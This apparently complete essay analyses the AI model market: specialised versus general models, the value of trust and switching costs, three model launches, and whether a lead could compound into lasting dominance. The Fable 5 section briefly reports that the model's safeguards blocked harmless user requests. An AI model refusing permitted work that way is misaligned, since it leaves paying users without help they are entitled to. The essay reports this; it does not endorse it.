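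An investment in a specialised model may also lose its value quickly, because a new general model can outperform the specialised one. The best-known example is BloombergGPT, a 50-billion-parameter model that the financial data company Bloomberg described in March 2023. About half of its training text was financial. General models such as GPT-4 soon matched or beat it on many finance tasks without such specialised training.

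Legal AI has partly followed the same pattern. In Artificial Analysis' version of the legal benchmark, Kimi K2.6 didn't fully pass any tasks, while its general successor, Kimi K3, passed 26.7%, according to Moonshot's Kimi website. That gain is far larger than any Fireworks achieved by training K2.6 on legal work, although the two tests used different software and graders. Unlike Bloomberg, though, Harvey didn't train its own base model, so it could move its tasks and criteria to Kimi K3 and start from a higher level.

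General models also lead the most recent outside ranking, though not in order of overall capability. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) tested 44 models on 120 private tasks from Harvey's benchmark.

| Model, 19 November 2026 | Tasks fully passed | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 27.1% | $10.55 |
| Muse Ember | 25.0% | $0.12 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 16.3% | $7.33 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 14.2% | $0.61 |
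| Kimi K3 | 12.9% | $4.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 5.0% | $19.37 |

Fable 5.2 shared the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index that month, but it came 37th here and was one of the most expensive models to run. Its predecessor, Fable 5, had led the Artificial Analysis (2026) test in July with 14.2%. Such a large change is probably due as much to the test as to the models. The average task in Harvey's training set has about 50 criteria. If a model has a 91% chance of meeting each criterion, independently of the others, it gets a perfect score on 0.9% of such tasks. Raising that chance to 96% increases the share to 13%. A model that repeatedly makes one small omission can therefore score very badly even if most of its work is excellent.

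Tenet isn't in the Vals AI ranking. Harvey has published most of the benchmark's tasks, so the makers of general models can train on similar work, and some may be acquiring Harvey's domain knowledge that way.

Cursor's models are clearer evidence that specialised training can bring a cheaper model close to the frontier. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that Cursor started with the open-weight Kimi K2.5 and trained it further on a large collection of code. Cursor then gave the model realistic programming tasks in the same software its customers use, and rewarded good results. To make the model answer simple requests faster, Cursor also penalised unnecessary work, and the first extra steps added the most to the penalty.

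*Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the successor, Composer 2.5, scored 63.2% on Cursor's own benchmark, against 64.8% for Claude Opus 4.7. On Artificial Analysis' coding index, it cost $0.44 per task, compared with $4.14 for Opus. Cursor built its benchmark from its own engineers' work and trained Composer in the same application, which gives Composer an advantage. Cursor's customers also benefit from that advantage because they use the model in that application.

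Even so, Cursor decided it needed more than domain knowledge. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of the company in August 2026 (Moon, 2026, *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor*). Cursor named access to computing capacity as a main benefit of the deal, and it is now training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much computation (Cursor, 2026). The price suggests that Cursor's users, data and skill were very valuable even to a company that already had chips and models, and Cursor's reasons for selling suggest that they were worth more with a stronger base model.

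A general model can learn some domain knowledge, such as published law and accounting rules, in ordinary training. Standards that experts apply but rarely write down are harder to learn, though companies can pay experts to write them down, as Harvey did. The model can't learn from a firm's private records and past decisions unless the firm provides them.

### Trust and the unused savings from open models

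A buyer often can't check a model's work or see what happens to the data it sends, so it may pay more for a supplier it trusts, even if another model has the same benchmark score. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, tried to put a value on trust and the other hidden reasons for choosing closed models.

One study looked on OpenRouter for cases in which someone used a closed model although an open one cost less and scored higher. It calculated that switching would have saved users between $104 million and $146 million in 2025, or 57% to 80% of all spending on the platform. Applying the middle of that range to an estimated $35.1 billion market gave savings of $24.8 billion a year. Other estimates of market size and the share saved gave totals from $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion.

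These figures measure a difference in price, and the benefit to buyers could be much smaller, because a company that pays more may be getting more reliable service or a better contract. The calculation also assumes that prices would stay the same. If most customers threatened to leave, the closed suppliers would probably cut their prices, and buyers could save money without switching. OpenRouter's customers are also a small part of the market and may not be typical of the rest.

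Nagle and Yue suggest switching costs, brand, trust and reluctance to use foreign models as explanations, but they cannot separate these with their data. The later rise of Chinese open-weight models on OpenRouter helps a little, since it shows that any reluctance developers felt about using foreign models didn't stop them for long. Large enterprises have switched to these models much less, and trust may matter more to them.

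An open-weight model's country of origin also raises concerns about where data goes and how the model behaves. An American company that uses DeepSeek's own service sends its data to a Chinese company. If it runs the same weights on its own servers, or pays a trustworthy American host to do so, the data need not leave the country, but the model might still write insecure code or give slanted answers on political subjects.

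Using a host creates another uncertainty, because the same model can work differently between hosts. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* examined 29 providers in late 2025, 23 of which offered DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models. Their listed prices were often similar, but they differed more in speed, how much text they accepted and whether they supported the functions an application needed. When a request failed, some returned the wrong error code or an empty message, which makes it hard for a customer's software to recover.

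Choosing the right host can save money or time. In one comparison, using Qwen3-32B through the best available host cost 37.8% less than buying directly from its developer. In another, choosing the best host nearly doubled the speed of DeepSeek-V3.2. The study didn't check whether the answers were equally good, and a host can lower its costs by storing the model's weights less precisely, which may reduce quality. The researchers also work on a service that directs requests between hosts, so they have an interest in finding such differences.

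A closed model has fewer of these problems because its developer controls the service, but buyers have to trust the developer with their data. Millward reports that Nadella predicts customers will increasingly choose vendors that can prove they don't use company knowledge for their own benefit. Microsoft sells services on that promise, so the prediction also promotes its own products. Running an open-weight model privately is one way to get the same protection without having to trust a vendor.

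A more capable model can provide only part of what a trusted supplier offers. It makes fewer mistakes and may help its user find the rest, but it can't give its maker a long record of reliable service, accept legal responsibility for an error, or make it lawful to send a patient's records abroad.

### Quality that buyers can see and benchmarks can't

Buyers may have chosen closed models in 2025 not out of trust but because those models were better at real work in ways that benchmarks missed. If so, most of the savings that buyers seemed to pass up were not real.

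Demirer and colleagues suggested that a price gap between AI models could reflect either the creator's reputation or unmeasured quality. Their price regressions, as summarised by whoisnnamdi in *Tokens Aren't Fungible*, don't settle which explanation is right. Measured intelligence alone explained only 10% of the variation in prices. Adding the identity of a model's creator to a fuller set of characteristics explained another 13%, but this could equally be due to reputation or to better quality that the intelligence index didn't measure.

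Benchmarks probably miss a lot. The Cursor team found that public scores were often only loosely related to a coding model's usefulness. On a well-known test of software repair, the small Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 73.3% and GPT-5 scored 74.9%, but the gap between them was much wider on a broader set of tasks. Some test answers had also leaked into the models' training data.

Real coding jobs also differ from those in public benchmarks. In Cursor's tests, taken from its engineers' work, the median job required changes to 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 lines in two public benchmarks. The instructions were also much shorter, so the model had to work out more of what the user wanted. Cursor had a commercial reason to promote its own test, but Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* similarly argues that public benchmarks seem to miss many of the frontier models' most impressive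 advantages over open ones.

The timing of the switch to open-weight models also suggests that quality had held them back more than distrust had, because the switch followed improvements in how well they worked as agents. If distrust had been the main obstacle, those improvements should have made less difference. Lower prices and growing familiarity could also have contributed.

Some buyers, though, underestimated the cheaper models. Lindy, which makes AI assistants, moved all of its traffic from Anthropic's models to DeepSeek V4. The company, quoted by the investor Tunguz, said the switch saved millions of dollars and improved performance on many of its core uses. This is one company's experience, and companies that regret a switch are less likely to announce it.

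The search experiment suggests a way to test the two explanations, which nobody appears to have tried yet. Researchers could pay a random group of companies to use an open-weight model for their normal work for a month, then let them choose freely. If hidden quality explains the preference for closed models, most companies would go back to them. If companies are mistaken about quality, many would stay with the open-weight model, as the users who tried Bing did with Bing. Offering the same open-weight model under an unfamiliar name and a well-known one would show how much the brand matters.

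### Switching costs

A company that trusts a cheaper model still has to test it and adapt its software. Suppose it spends s dollars a year on models, could save a fraction d by switching, and expects to use the new model for T years before changing again. If switching costs C dollars, it saves money only when

d × s × T > C

If switching to a cheaper model costs $20,000 in engineering work and saves 70% for six months, a company must have been spending at least $57,000 a year on AI to benefit. At the median rate of spending in Ramp's data, a company with 100 employees spends about $20,000 a year. It would save less than $7,000 in six months, so it could be right to stay with an expensive model. For Lindy, with millions of dollars at stake, the same engineering cost is trivial.

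Open-weight models improve quickly, which gives buyers more opportunities to switch but less time to recover the cost of each switch. A buyer may therefore sensibly skip several better models and switch only when the saving is large.

Many buyers also do not look for alternatives. Just over half of OpenRouter's users used only one model, even though switching is easy there, according to whoisnnamdi's summary of the data from Demirer and colleagues. OpenRouter's explanation is that customers become attached to the first model that solves a difficult problem for them, because they build their software and data around it. In the search experiment, by contrast, the estimated cost of switching was close to zero, and inattention kept about a third of users from switching.

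AI could reduce switching costs. An agent can rewrite a company's instructions for a new model, run the company's tests on both the old and new models, and investigate where their answers differ. If that cut the cost in the example from $20,000 to $2,000, the company with 100 employees would gain by switching. The leader's own agent might well be the best at this work, and the leader's customers could use it to move to a cheaper rival.

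## Three model launches as tests of capability

Some new models combine capability, price and distribution in unusual ways, which helps to separate their effects. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was a strong coding model from a company whose products few consumers used. DeepSeek R1 was nearly as capable as the best models at a small fraction of the usual price. Claude Fable 5 was the best model businesses could buy, and one of the most expensive.

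### Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 20 June 2024 and never changed its price. In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) put its share of paid revenue on OpenRouter at 83% in February 2025. Its share of tokens was lower, at 47%, because the token total includes free and little-known models.

A lead in overall capability can't explain this. Epoch AI scores Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130.0 on its Capabilities Index, against 128.8 for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 132.7 for Google's September 2024 version of Gemini 1.5 Pro. The best score rose about 20 points in the 14 months after Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out, so its lead over GPT-4o equaled less than a month of progress. In the logit model of demand, a model with a one-month lead sells only about 27% more tokens than an equally priced rival.

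Anthropic also released an improved version in October 2024 under the same name, so developers in February were buying a better model than the one from June. More importantly, about half of OpenRouter's traffic is programming, where Claude was strongest, and a lead there could have counted for much more than the overall score. But popular coding applications that used Claude by default, or qualities that benchmarks missed, could have had the same effect, and revenue figures can't separate these explanations.

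Claude 3.5 Sonnet dominated OpenRouter in February 2025, but only about 3.4% of US businesses were paying Anthropic that month. That figure is derived from Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic*, which reports that 7% were paying in March, up 3.6 percentage points in one month. By October the figure was 14.3%, still well below OpenAI's 35.8%. A count of firms isn't comparable with a share of revenue, but the contrast suggests that a model can win the buyers who compare models long before most firms have bought anything from its maker.

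Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost three-quarters of its revenue share within four weeks of the release of its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in late February. Rivals released comparable models in the same weeks, and Zhang and colleagues use the case to illustrate how quickly a version loses its position. But it is a poor example of losing to rivals. Fradkin found no visible drop in the use of GPT-4o or DeepSeek, which suggests that most of the customers moved from one Claude to the next.

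That move was easy, since the new model had the same price and the same supplier. Coding applications also adopt new models quickly. Zhang and colleagues found that the median frontier version was among a coding application's ten most used models within a week of joining the platform. Anthropic therefore kept most of the business that its old model lost. Its jump among US businesses came the following month. But it had introduced a preview of its coding tool, Claude Code, on the same day as the new model, so the better model may not explain the whole jump.

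### DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a reasoning model, on 20 January 2025. R1 came close to OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and coding tests, and DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens, compared with $15 for o1. R1 didn't advance the frontier, so its launch was closer to a test of price than of capability. The open weights and heavy publicity were also new.

Consumers responded first, and DeepSeek's free app topped Apple's US download chart within a week. The app gave everyone a reasoning model at a time when OpenAI reserved o1 for paying customers, and news coverage made many people curious. The low API price can't have directly caused the downloads, because the app's users don't pay for tokens. By 2026 DeepSeek's American app audience was shrinking, even as developers made its newer models the most used on OpenRouter.

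Rivals' list prices mostly didn't fall that winter, which suggests that rivals didn't feel forced to match R1's price. Zhang and colleagues counted only 17 price cuts among 246 paid models on OpenRouter between 20 January and 16 March 2025, and five were DeepSeek's own. Prices changed at a rate of 1.1 times per model per year, less often than in 2024. The models that had been most expensive relative to DeepSeek V3, the company's earlier model, became 9% cheaper on average, while the cheapest became 5% more expensive.

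Developers compete on price mainly by releasing new models. Between February 2024 and October 2026, the price of a given level of quality fell by 71% a year, almost entirely because developers released better or cheaper models rather than cutting the prices of existing ones. R1 was part of that decline, and it could have greatly influenced what rivals charged for their next models even if they never cut the price of an existing one.

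Developers' use of R1 is hard to judge from revenue, because several hosts offered it free. Free models, including R1 and some from other companies, accounted for a third of the tokens that Zhang and colleagues could match to a known model in the first half of 2025, up from 1% in the previous half-year.

Low prices can also limit what a successful launch earns. Suppose a model is as good as its rival and costs a tenth as much. With the main estimate of price sensitivity, λ = 0.69, it sells about five times as many tokens as its rival but earns half as much revenue. With λ = 1.87, the highest of the estimates based on profit margins, it sells 74 times as many tokens and earns over seven times as much revenue. Because λ is uncertain, it is unclear whether a cheap model can overtake an expensive one in revenue or only in use.

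DeepSeek had little room to profit from its low prices, because anyone could use its published weights to sell access to the same model. At the median, it charged only about 11% more than the cheapest other host of the same model. Alibaba, which also publishes its weights, charged nearly six times as much as the cheapest host of its models.

Several governments barred DeepSeek's app from official devices in early 2025 over worries about sending data to China, which many companies shared. By mid-2026, according to Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*, demand for Chinese models had not visibly reduced the number of businesses paying OpenAI or Anthropic. Kharazian (2026), in *Addressing myths on business AI spend*, put open-weight models at 1% of business spending on AI, excluding models that companies run themselves. He compares them to low-cost airlines, which hold down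 large carriers' prices far more than their share of passengers would suggest.

This comparison has some support. *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that by September 2026 OpenAI had cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, to less than the price of some Chinese open-weight models. But that was more than a year and a half after R1, and by then OpenAI faced much better open models. Tunguz calculates in *Model release exhaustion* that DeepSeek V4 Pro reached 80% of the best model's score in May 2026. DeepSeek also nearly quadrupled the price of V4 Flash in August 2026, after developers had adopted it, so part of the original discount was promotional.

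### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* called it the best AI model ever to reach the market. The launch should have been a good test of whether businesses pay for the best model, but the model's terms, availability and competition changed repeatedly over the summer.

| Date in 2026 | What changed |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Fable 5 goes on sale at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens |
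| 12 June | A US government order leads Anthropic to withdraw it |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns |
| July | OpenAI launches GPT-5.6 Sol at about half the price |
| 24 July | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5 |
| 2 September | Anthropic releases Fable 5.1 and relaxes its data-retention rule |
| 9 November | Anthropic releases Fable 5.2 at $8 and $40 |

After a month, Fable 5 made up 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of their spending there. GPT-5.6 Sol made up 25% of the tokens that businesses bought from OpenAI and 23% of their spending. Fortune's *Has corporate AI spend reached an inflection point* (2026) and Gizmodo's *Businesses Are Shunning Anthropic’s Fable 5 for Cheaper Models* later put Fable 5's share of spending at 11%, but they add little independent support because Gizmodo's figure came from Ramp and Fortune's probably did too.

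These percentages understate Fable's sales relative to Sol's, because Anthropic sold more than OpenAI did. Ramp estimated that businesses spent about 75% as much on Fable as on Sol in July. Together with the shares above, this implies that they spent about 1.5 times as much on Anthropic's models as on OpenAI's. On these figures, Fable made up about 7% of the two companies' combined sales, and Sol about 9%.

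### How much of Fable's weak sales price can explain

Fable was priced at twice as much as Anthropic's next best model, Opus 4.8, according to Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026). Businesses paid about twice as much for a Fable token as for Anthropic's other tokens on average. Tokens from Sol, OpenAI's flagship, cost them about 10% less than OpenAI's other tokens, perhaps because of larger discounts for stored input.

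In the demand model, doubling an AI model's price multiplies its relative sales by 2^(−λ). Fable should therefore have sold 62% as many tokens as an equally capable model at half the price if λ = 0.69, or 27% as many if λ = 1.87.

Fable 5's actual sales were lower still. Willison (2026) reproduces Ramp's breakdown of July spending by Claude model, in which Opus 4.8 had 28.0% and Fable 5 had 8.0%. Fable cost twice as much per token, so it sold about a seventh as many tokens as Opus 4.8. Price alone could explain this only if λ were about 2.8, which is higher than all of the estimates by Zhang and colleagues. Fable was also supposed to be the better model, which should have raised its sales.

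The calculation has two weaknesses. If Fable wrote more tokens per job, its effective price was more than double. Some companies may also not have switched by July. Slow switching probably mattered less for developers, since a new frontier model's share within an OpenRouter application usually peaks after about four weeks. Still, price is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### Data retention, the withdrawal and cheaper alternatives

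Anthropic required at least 30 days of data retention for Fable 5 so that it could look for misuse spread across many sessions and accounts. The requirement covered more than Fable's own answers because, according to Anthropic, a customer could not have zero data retention in any workspace where Fable was available. A bank that had promised its clients that outside suppliers would not retain their data might therefore have had to block the model altogether.

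Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* acknowledges that many enterprises found the data retention requirement difficult, especially in regulated industries. Anthropic offered eligible customers zero retention while it built a system that keeps the records in their own cloud accounts. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, dates the change to early September, so the original rule applied throughout the summer.

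To explain the rest of the shortfall, the rule would have had to exclude customers who account for about half of all spending if λ is 1.87, or about three-quarters if λ is 0.69. Either share seems too high for Ramp's technology-heavy sample. The rule may have had a larger effect among the big enterprises that Ramp's data doesn't cover.

The government order is a weaker explanation for July's figures, since Fable was back on sale by then. Valletta Software's *Claude Fable 5 Is Back* reports that the export-control order came after researchers at Amazon found a way around the model's safeguards. The order covered only foreign users, but Anthropic withdrew the model for everyone. Customers of Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds had to wait longer for it to return. Some companies may also have hesitated to build on a model that a government had just taken off the market.

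Subscribers had less access too. Anthropic had planned to include Fable in its subscriptions only until 22 June and then charge for it separately, probably because the company was short of computing capacity, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*. From 20 July it included the model in its more expensive plans, at half the usual limits. Early users also complained that the safeguards blocked harmless requests. A weaker Claude model often answered the requests that the safeguards flagged, so some people who chose Fable got less than they had paid for.

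Cheaper alternatives then became more attractive. Opus 5 accounted for 3.5% of July's spending even though it was available for only eight days. At that rate, its share over a full month would have been about 13.6%, compared with Fable's 8.0%. Launch excitement probably raised the figure, but Anthropic had evidently given its customers another good reason to skip its most expensive model. Opus 5 wasn't yet available in the first three weeks of July, so it can't explain Fable's weak sales during that period.

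Anthropic loses much less when customers switch to another Claude model than when they switch to OpenAI. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July, according to Financial Times figures quoted by Willison. Roytburg reports that in early September businesses were paying Anthropic an average of 90 cents per million tokens and OpenAI 48 cents. So they were willing to pay a premium for Claude, even if few of them wanted to pay Fable's price.

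### Whether Fable 5.2 did better

Fable 5.2 cost 20% less than the original, eligible customers could use it with zero data retention, and it had a clearer lead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the cheaper Opus 5.5 beat Fable 5.1 on almost every test. That left little reason to pay for Fable during much of the autumn. But Fable 5.2 beat Opus 5.5 by 41.3% to 21.3% on a test of freelance jobs and by 49.1% to 45.5% on one of the coding tests.

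Businesses spent 5.5% more on Anthropic's models in November, the month of the launch, and 6.2% less on OpenAI's, according to Kharazian. Spending on Anthropic's models had grown only 0.5% in October. But these figures combine all of a company's models, and OpenAI released the equally capable GPT-6.2 Astra in the same month. Anthropic's other models or price cuts at OpenAI could account for the difference. Fable 5.2 may have done much better than Fable 5, but the spending totals aren't enough to establish that.

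Later data complicate Ramp's summer conclusion that Fable 5 marked an upper limit on what businesses would pay. Kharazian reports that models costing more than $15 per million output tokens made up 25% of a firm's AI spending soon after it began to spend regularly, and 64% by its 21st month. Firms may learn where better models are worth the money. But the firms with a 21-month record are early adopters, and newer customers may never spend the same way. The $15 threshold is also far below Fable's price, so a firm can spend heavily on expensive models without buying the most expensive one.

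Anthropic recommends Opus 5.5 for most everyday coding and knowledge work and Fable 5.2 for only the hardest technical jobs. If customers follow that advice, Fable should account for a small share of Anthropic's tokens. Its success depends on how much customers will pay for those jobs.

### The limits of three cases

Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed that a model can win developers without a large consumer audience, and Fable 5 showed that the best model doesn't always outsell its maker's cheaper ones. After R1, it is hard to argue that a near-frontier model at a tenth of the price must force immediate price cuts.

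Three cases can't show how often such launches occur, and these three are famous because they were unusual. Zhang and colleagues recorded 30 frontier versions entering OpenRouter up to May 2026, and most of them attracted far less attention. A fair estimate of what capability is worth has to include those too. The cases also measure success differently. The 83% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a share of everything developers paid for on one platform, while Fable's 11.4% is a share of one company's sales.

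Fable's withdrawal on 12 June could provide better evidence than any of the launches, because neither its price nor its customers' needs had changed. Ramp has daily records of token use and could check whether the firms that had started using Fable switched to Opus 4.8, switched to OpenAI or bought less. If nearly all chose Opus, Anthropic did not need to have the best model to keep its customers. But Fable had been on sale for only three days, so the sample would be small and made up of the most eager buyers.

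## Whether a lead in the market can grow into lasting dominance

Leads in the AI market have been short so far. A typical frontier version loses half its revenue share within twelve weeks, and the best model has passed from one company to another several times since 2025. But a company could turn a short lead into a long one if the lead helped it improve faster than its rivals. Its models might speed up its own research or earn money to pay for more computing capacity, and it could keep its best system for itself instead of selling it.

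### The argument that a lead compounds

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes how quickly a system's intelligence grows with a simple ratio:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to improve further. Once the system does most of this work itself, each improvement adds to the effort behind the next one. Progress then accelerates unless recalcitrance rises as fast. Bostrom noted that leading projects in past technologies were usually a few months to a few years apart. If the transition took only days or weeks, one project would probably finish before the next one started, but if it took decades, several could go through it at once.

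Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, defended a similar view in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson and compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. Suppose each improvement leads to m more of the same size. If m is 0.9, one improvement leads to 10 in total, because 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If m is 0.99, it leads to 100, and if m is 1 or more, the total has no limit. A project that reached m = 1 slightly before its rivals could soon be far ahead of them, even if it had looked much like them a month earlier.

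Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) applies the idea to whole economies. Countries that grow at the same steady rate keep the same relative size. If AI could do all human work, however, a country could use its output to create more labour, which would produce more output, and its growth rate would rise with its size. The essay illustrates this with the formula

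Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is output at the start and k sets the pace. Suppose one economy starts at 1.1 and another at 1, and k is 0.1, so the larger one first grows at 11% a year and the smaller at 10%. After nine years, the larger economy is 100 times its original size and the smaller is only ten times, so a 10% lead has become elevenfold. The formula cannot hold for much longer than that, since it gives the larger economy infinite output about a month later.

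### A lead in size and a lead in time

In this example, the smaller economy always reaches any given size eleven months after the larger one did. The gap in size grows only because eleven months of growth becomes much larger.

The difference between these two kinds of lead undermined a well-known argument by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), he assumed that AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. He argued that a country 30 years ahead during the Industrial Revolution could have conquered the rest of the world, so a lead of 0.3 to 3 years might be enough with AI. He gave at least a 30% chance that a single project would be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

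The leader could extend its lead without making more discoveries than everyone else combined, if it used what the others published and kept its own work secret. Suppose ten projects each make 100 discoveries a year, and nine of them publish everything while the leader publishes nothing. The leader can use 1,000 new discoveries a year and the others can use 900. After three years the leader is 300 discoveries ahead, which is four months of work for the other nine combined.

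Kokotajlo withdrew the argument in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If AI makes all ten projects ten times as fast, the leader's 300-discovery lead shrinks from four months to 12 days. The leader would have to hoard another 2,700 discoveries to get its four-month lead back, which would take 2.7 years even at the new speed. General progress therefore shortens a lead unless the leader produces much of that progress. Kokotajlo thought a company doing 30% of the important research at the start might still get far enough ahead. He also accepted that power might depend on the number of ideas rather than on time, in which case part of the original argument would still hold.

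### How imitation limits a lead

Suppose firms A and B start at the same size, and their annual growth rates are a and b. The number of years until A is ten times as large is

T = ln 10 / ln[(1 + a)/(1 + b)]

If A grows 50% a year and B grows 30%, this takes 16 years. Now suppose B can reproduce whatever A had L years earlier. However long they compete, the ratio of A's size to B's cannot exceed

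(1 + a)^L

With a lag of four months, Epoch AI's average for open-weight models, A can be at most 14% larger.

| Annual growth of A and B | Years until A is ten times as large, without copying | A's largest possible lead if B copies after four months | Lag that would allow a tenfold lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 30% | 16 | 14% | 5.7 years |
| 100% and 50% | 8 | 26% | 3.3 years |
| 900% and 200% | 1.9 | 115% | 1 year |

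If the lag stayed at four months, A would have to grow a thousandfold every year to be ten times as large as B. Fast copying therefore matters more than a large difference in growth rates, unless growth becomes extremely fast. This applies only to things B can copy. B can learn A's training methods, but it still has to buy its own chips and win its own customers, so a firm with a permanent four-month lead in technology could end up with most of the world's computing capacity.

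Copying can start before a model is on sale. Forethought argues that OpenAI's announcement of o1, with a graph of how performance rose with computing power, made similar systems much easier to build. DeepSeek released R1 about four months later. Once a model is on sale, rivals can also train their own models on its answers (distillation). A company that keeps its best model private prevents this but gives up the revenue from selling it.

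It is harder to predict how well a company can keep secrets. Britain tried to stop its early industrial technology from leaving the country and failed. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project, but according to Kokotajlo it still needed four more years to build a bomb. AI could make secrecy easier. A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* points out that a laboratory staffed by AI systems would have no employees to leak its methods or join a competitor, but today's laboratories have many employees who know how their models work.

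### Chip controls

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. These controls can slow a laboratory that already knows how to build a better model, because it still needs the chips to train and run that model. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

The long-term effect of controls depends on whether they delay a follower or reduce its growth rate. If A doubles in size each year and controls lengthen B's lag from four months to eight, A's largest possible lead rises from 26% to 59%. If B instead has too few chips to use what it copies, its lag keeps growing and A's lead has no fixed limit.

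Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, argues that controls delay competitors only for a limited time. Once one developer has demonstrated a capability, better hardware, more efficient algorithms and the spread of knowledge make it cheaper to reproduce. If the cost of reproducing a capability halves every year and controls triple it for a Chinese laboratory, the controls delay that laboratory by about 19 months. The same delay could apply to each new capability, so a gap at the frontier could last even though each delay is temporary.

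Chip controls explain only part of the gaps between current models. By Raschka's measure in December 2026, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was further behind the frontier than the best Chinese one, even though the controls do not stop Amazon from buying chips. A fair test of the controls' effect would compare Chinese laboratories that lost access to chips with similar ones that kept it, before and after a rule change.

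### Growth from many sources

Hanson's case against Yudkowsky began with the history of economic growth. Farming and industry each led to much faster growth through many small innovations made in different places, and neither depended on one team with one great idea. People who had not made the innovations could copy them or trade for the results. Hanson expected an AI project to depend on outsiders in the same way, since no team could produce all the tools and knowledge it needed.

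Yudkowsky replied that a small change in the design of a mind can matter more than a large stock of accumulated knowledge, as the difference between chimpanzees and humans suggests. The AI industry has so far looked more like Hanson's description. Several companies have used enormous amounts of data and computing to reach similar capabilities within months of one another. But people have done much of the research, so this record isn't enough to tell what would happen if AI did nearly all of it.

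Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) accepts that AI can speed up AI research, but argues that this does not require a single system that improves itself. Many specialised services could each do part of the work, such as designing a chip or testing a program. If companies sell these services, rivals can use them too. Anthropic, for example, uses Claude for its own research and also sells Claude Code to outside programmers. But a company could keep the best versions of its tools for itself.

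Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the others. In Forethought's example, the United States has 25% of world output and the other countries trade freely with one another. Their combined economy is three times as large, so under the formula above it would outgrow the American one. Forethought thinks a single country would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest, and would have to stop its technology from spreading.

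Turning a market lead into lasting dominance would be difficult because the leader's AI needs factories and workers that are mostly abroad. Forethought imagines American AI systems telling German workers how to build robots with German machines. If one company supplied all the AI, it could charge a monopoly price and keep most of the gains. If several companies competed, most of the gains might go to the German manufacturers. The robots would be in Germany in both cases. A few similarly capable AI suppliers could therefore be enough to stop the leader from taking most of the value.

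### When feedback outruns imitation

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from the research organisation RAND, examines when a lead grows faster than imitation can erode it. The model follows two economies, a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them in technology, in use of AI and in hardware. If hardware is plentiful and the technology gap would fade by itself, the lead still grows when

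β × ρ > λ₁ × λ₂

The lead grows if βρ is greater than λ₁λ₂. Here β measures how much wider use improves the technology, and ρ measures how much better technology widens use. The gaps in technology and use would shrink at annual rates λ₁ and λ₂ without this feedback. Suppose both rates are 0.2, so each gap would shrink by about a fifth a year and λ₁λ₂ is 0.04. If β is 0.1 and ρ is 0.3, βρ is 0.03 and the lead disappears. If β rises to 0.2, βρ is 0.06 and the lead grows.

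The modest gains from extra user data in web search and at Cursor suggest that β is small in some markets. But chip shortages do not necessarily help the follower, because in the model a leader can spend its higher income on hardware, use that hardware to improve its technology, and earn still more.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn from wide ranges, giving the leader a head start of between three months and two years. In about half of them, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. That share depends heavily on one assumption, so it is not an estimate of how likely dominance is. The simulations drew the rate at which the technology gap changes by itself uniformly from −0.3 to 0.5 a year, which made the gap self-reinforcing in about 62.5% of the runs.

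| Technology gap | Approximate number of runs | Runs with a hundredfold income gap | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows by itself | 2,500 | 1,942 | 78% |
| Fades by itself | 1,500 | 82 | 5% |

The upper limit of 0.5 comes from a rough calculation, which assumes that automating AI research makes software progress four times as fast and that the leader keeps a quarter of the resulting advantage after rivals imitate it. If the leader kept none of it, the gap would not reinforce itself in this way. The one-quarter figure is a guess, and it affects the result far more than the length of the head start does.

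Sytsma also tested a follower that waits to respond until the leader's income is five times its own. When the technology gap reinforced itself, even strong measures to restrict the leader's technology and hardware prevented a hundredfold gap in only 12% of cases. Sytsma assumes that AI can replace all human labour and that its owner can control it. The model has only one follower, so it doesn't show how well several weaker rivals could compete by sharing discoveries.

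### How much AI speeds up AI research

*When AI builds itself* reports that Anthropic's engineers each produced about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in an earlier period. The company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

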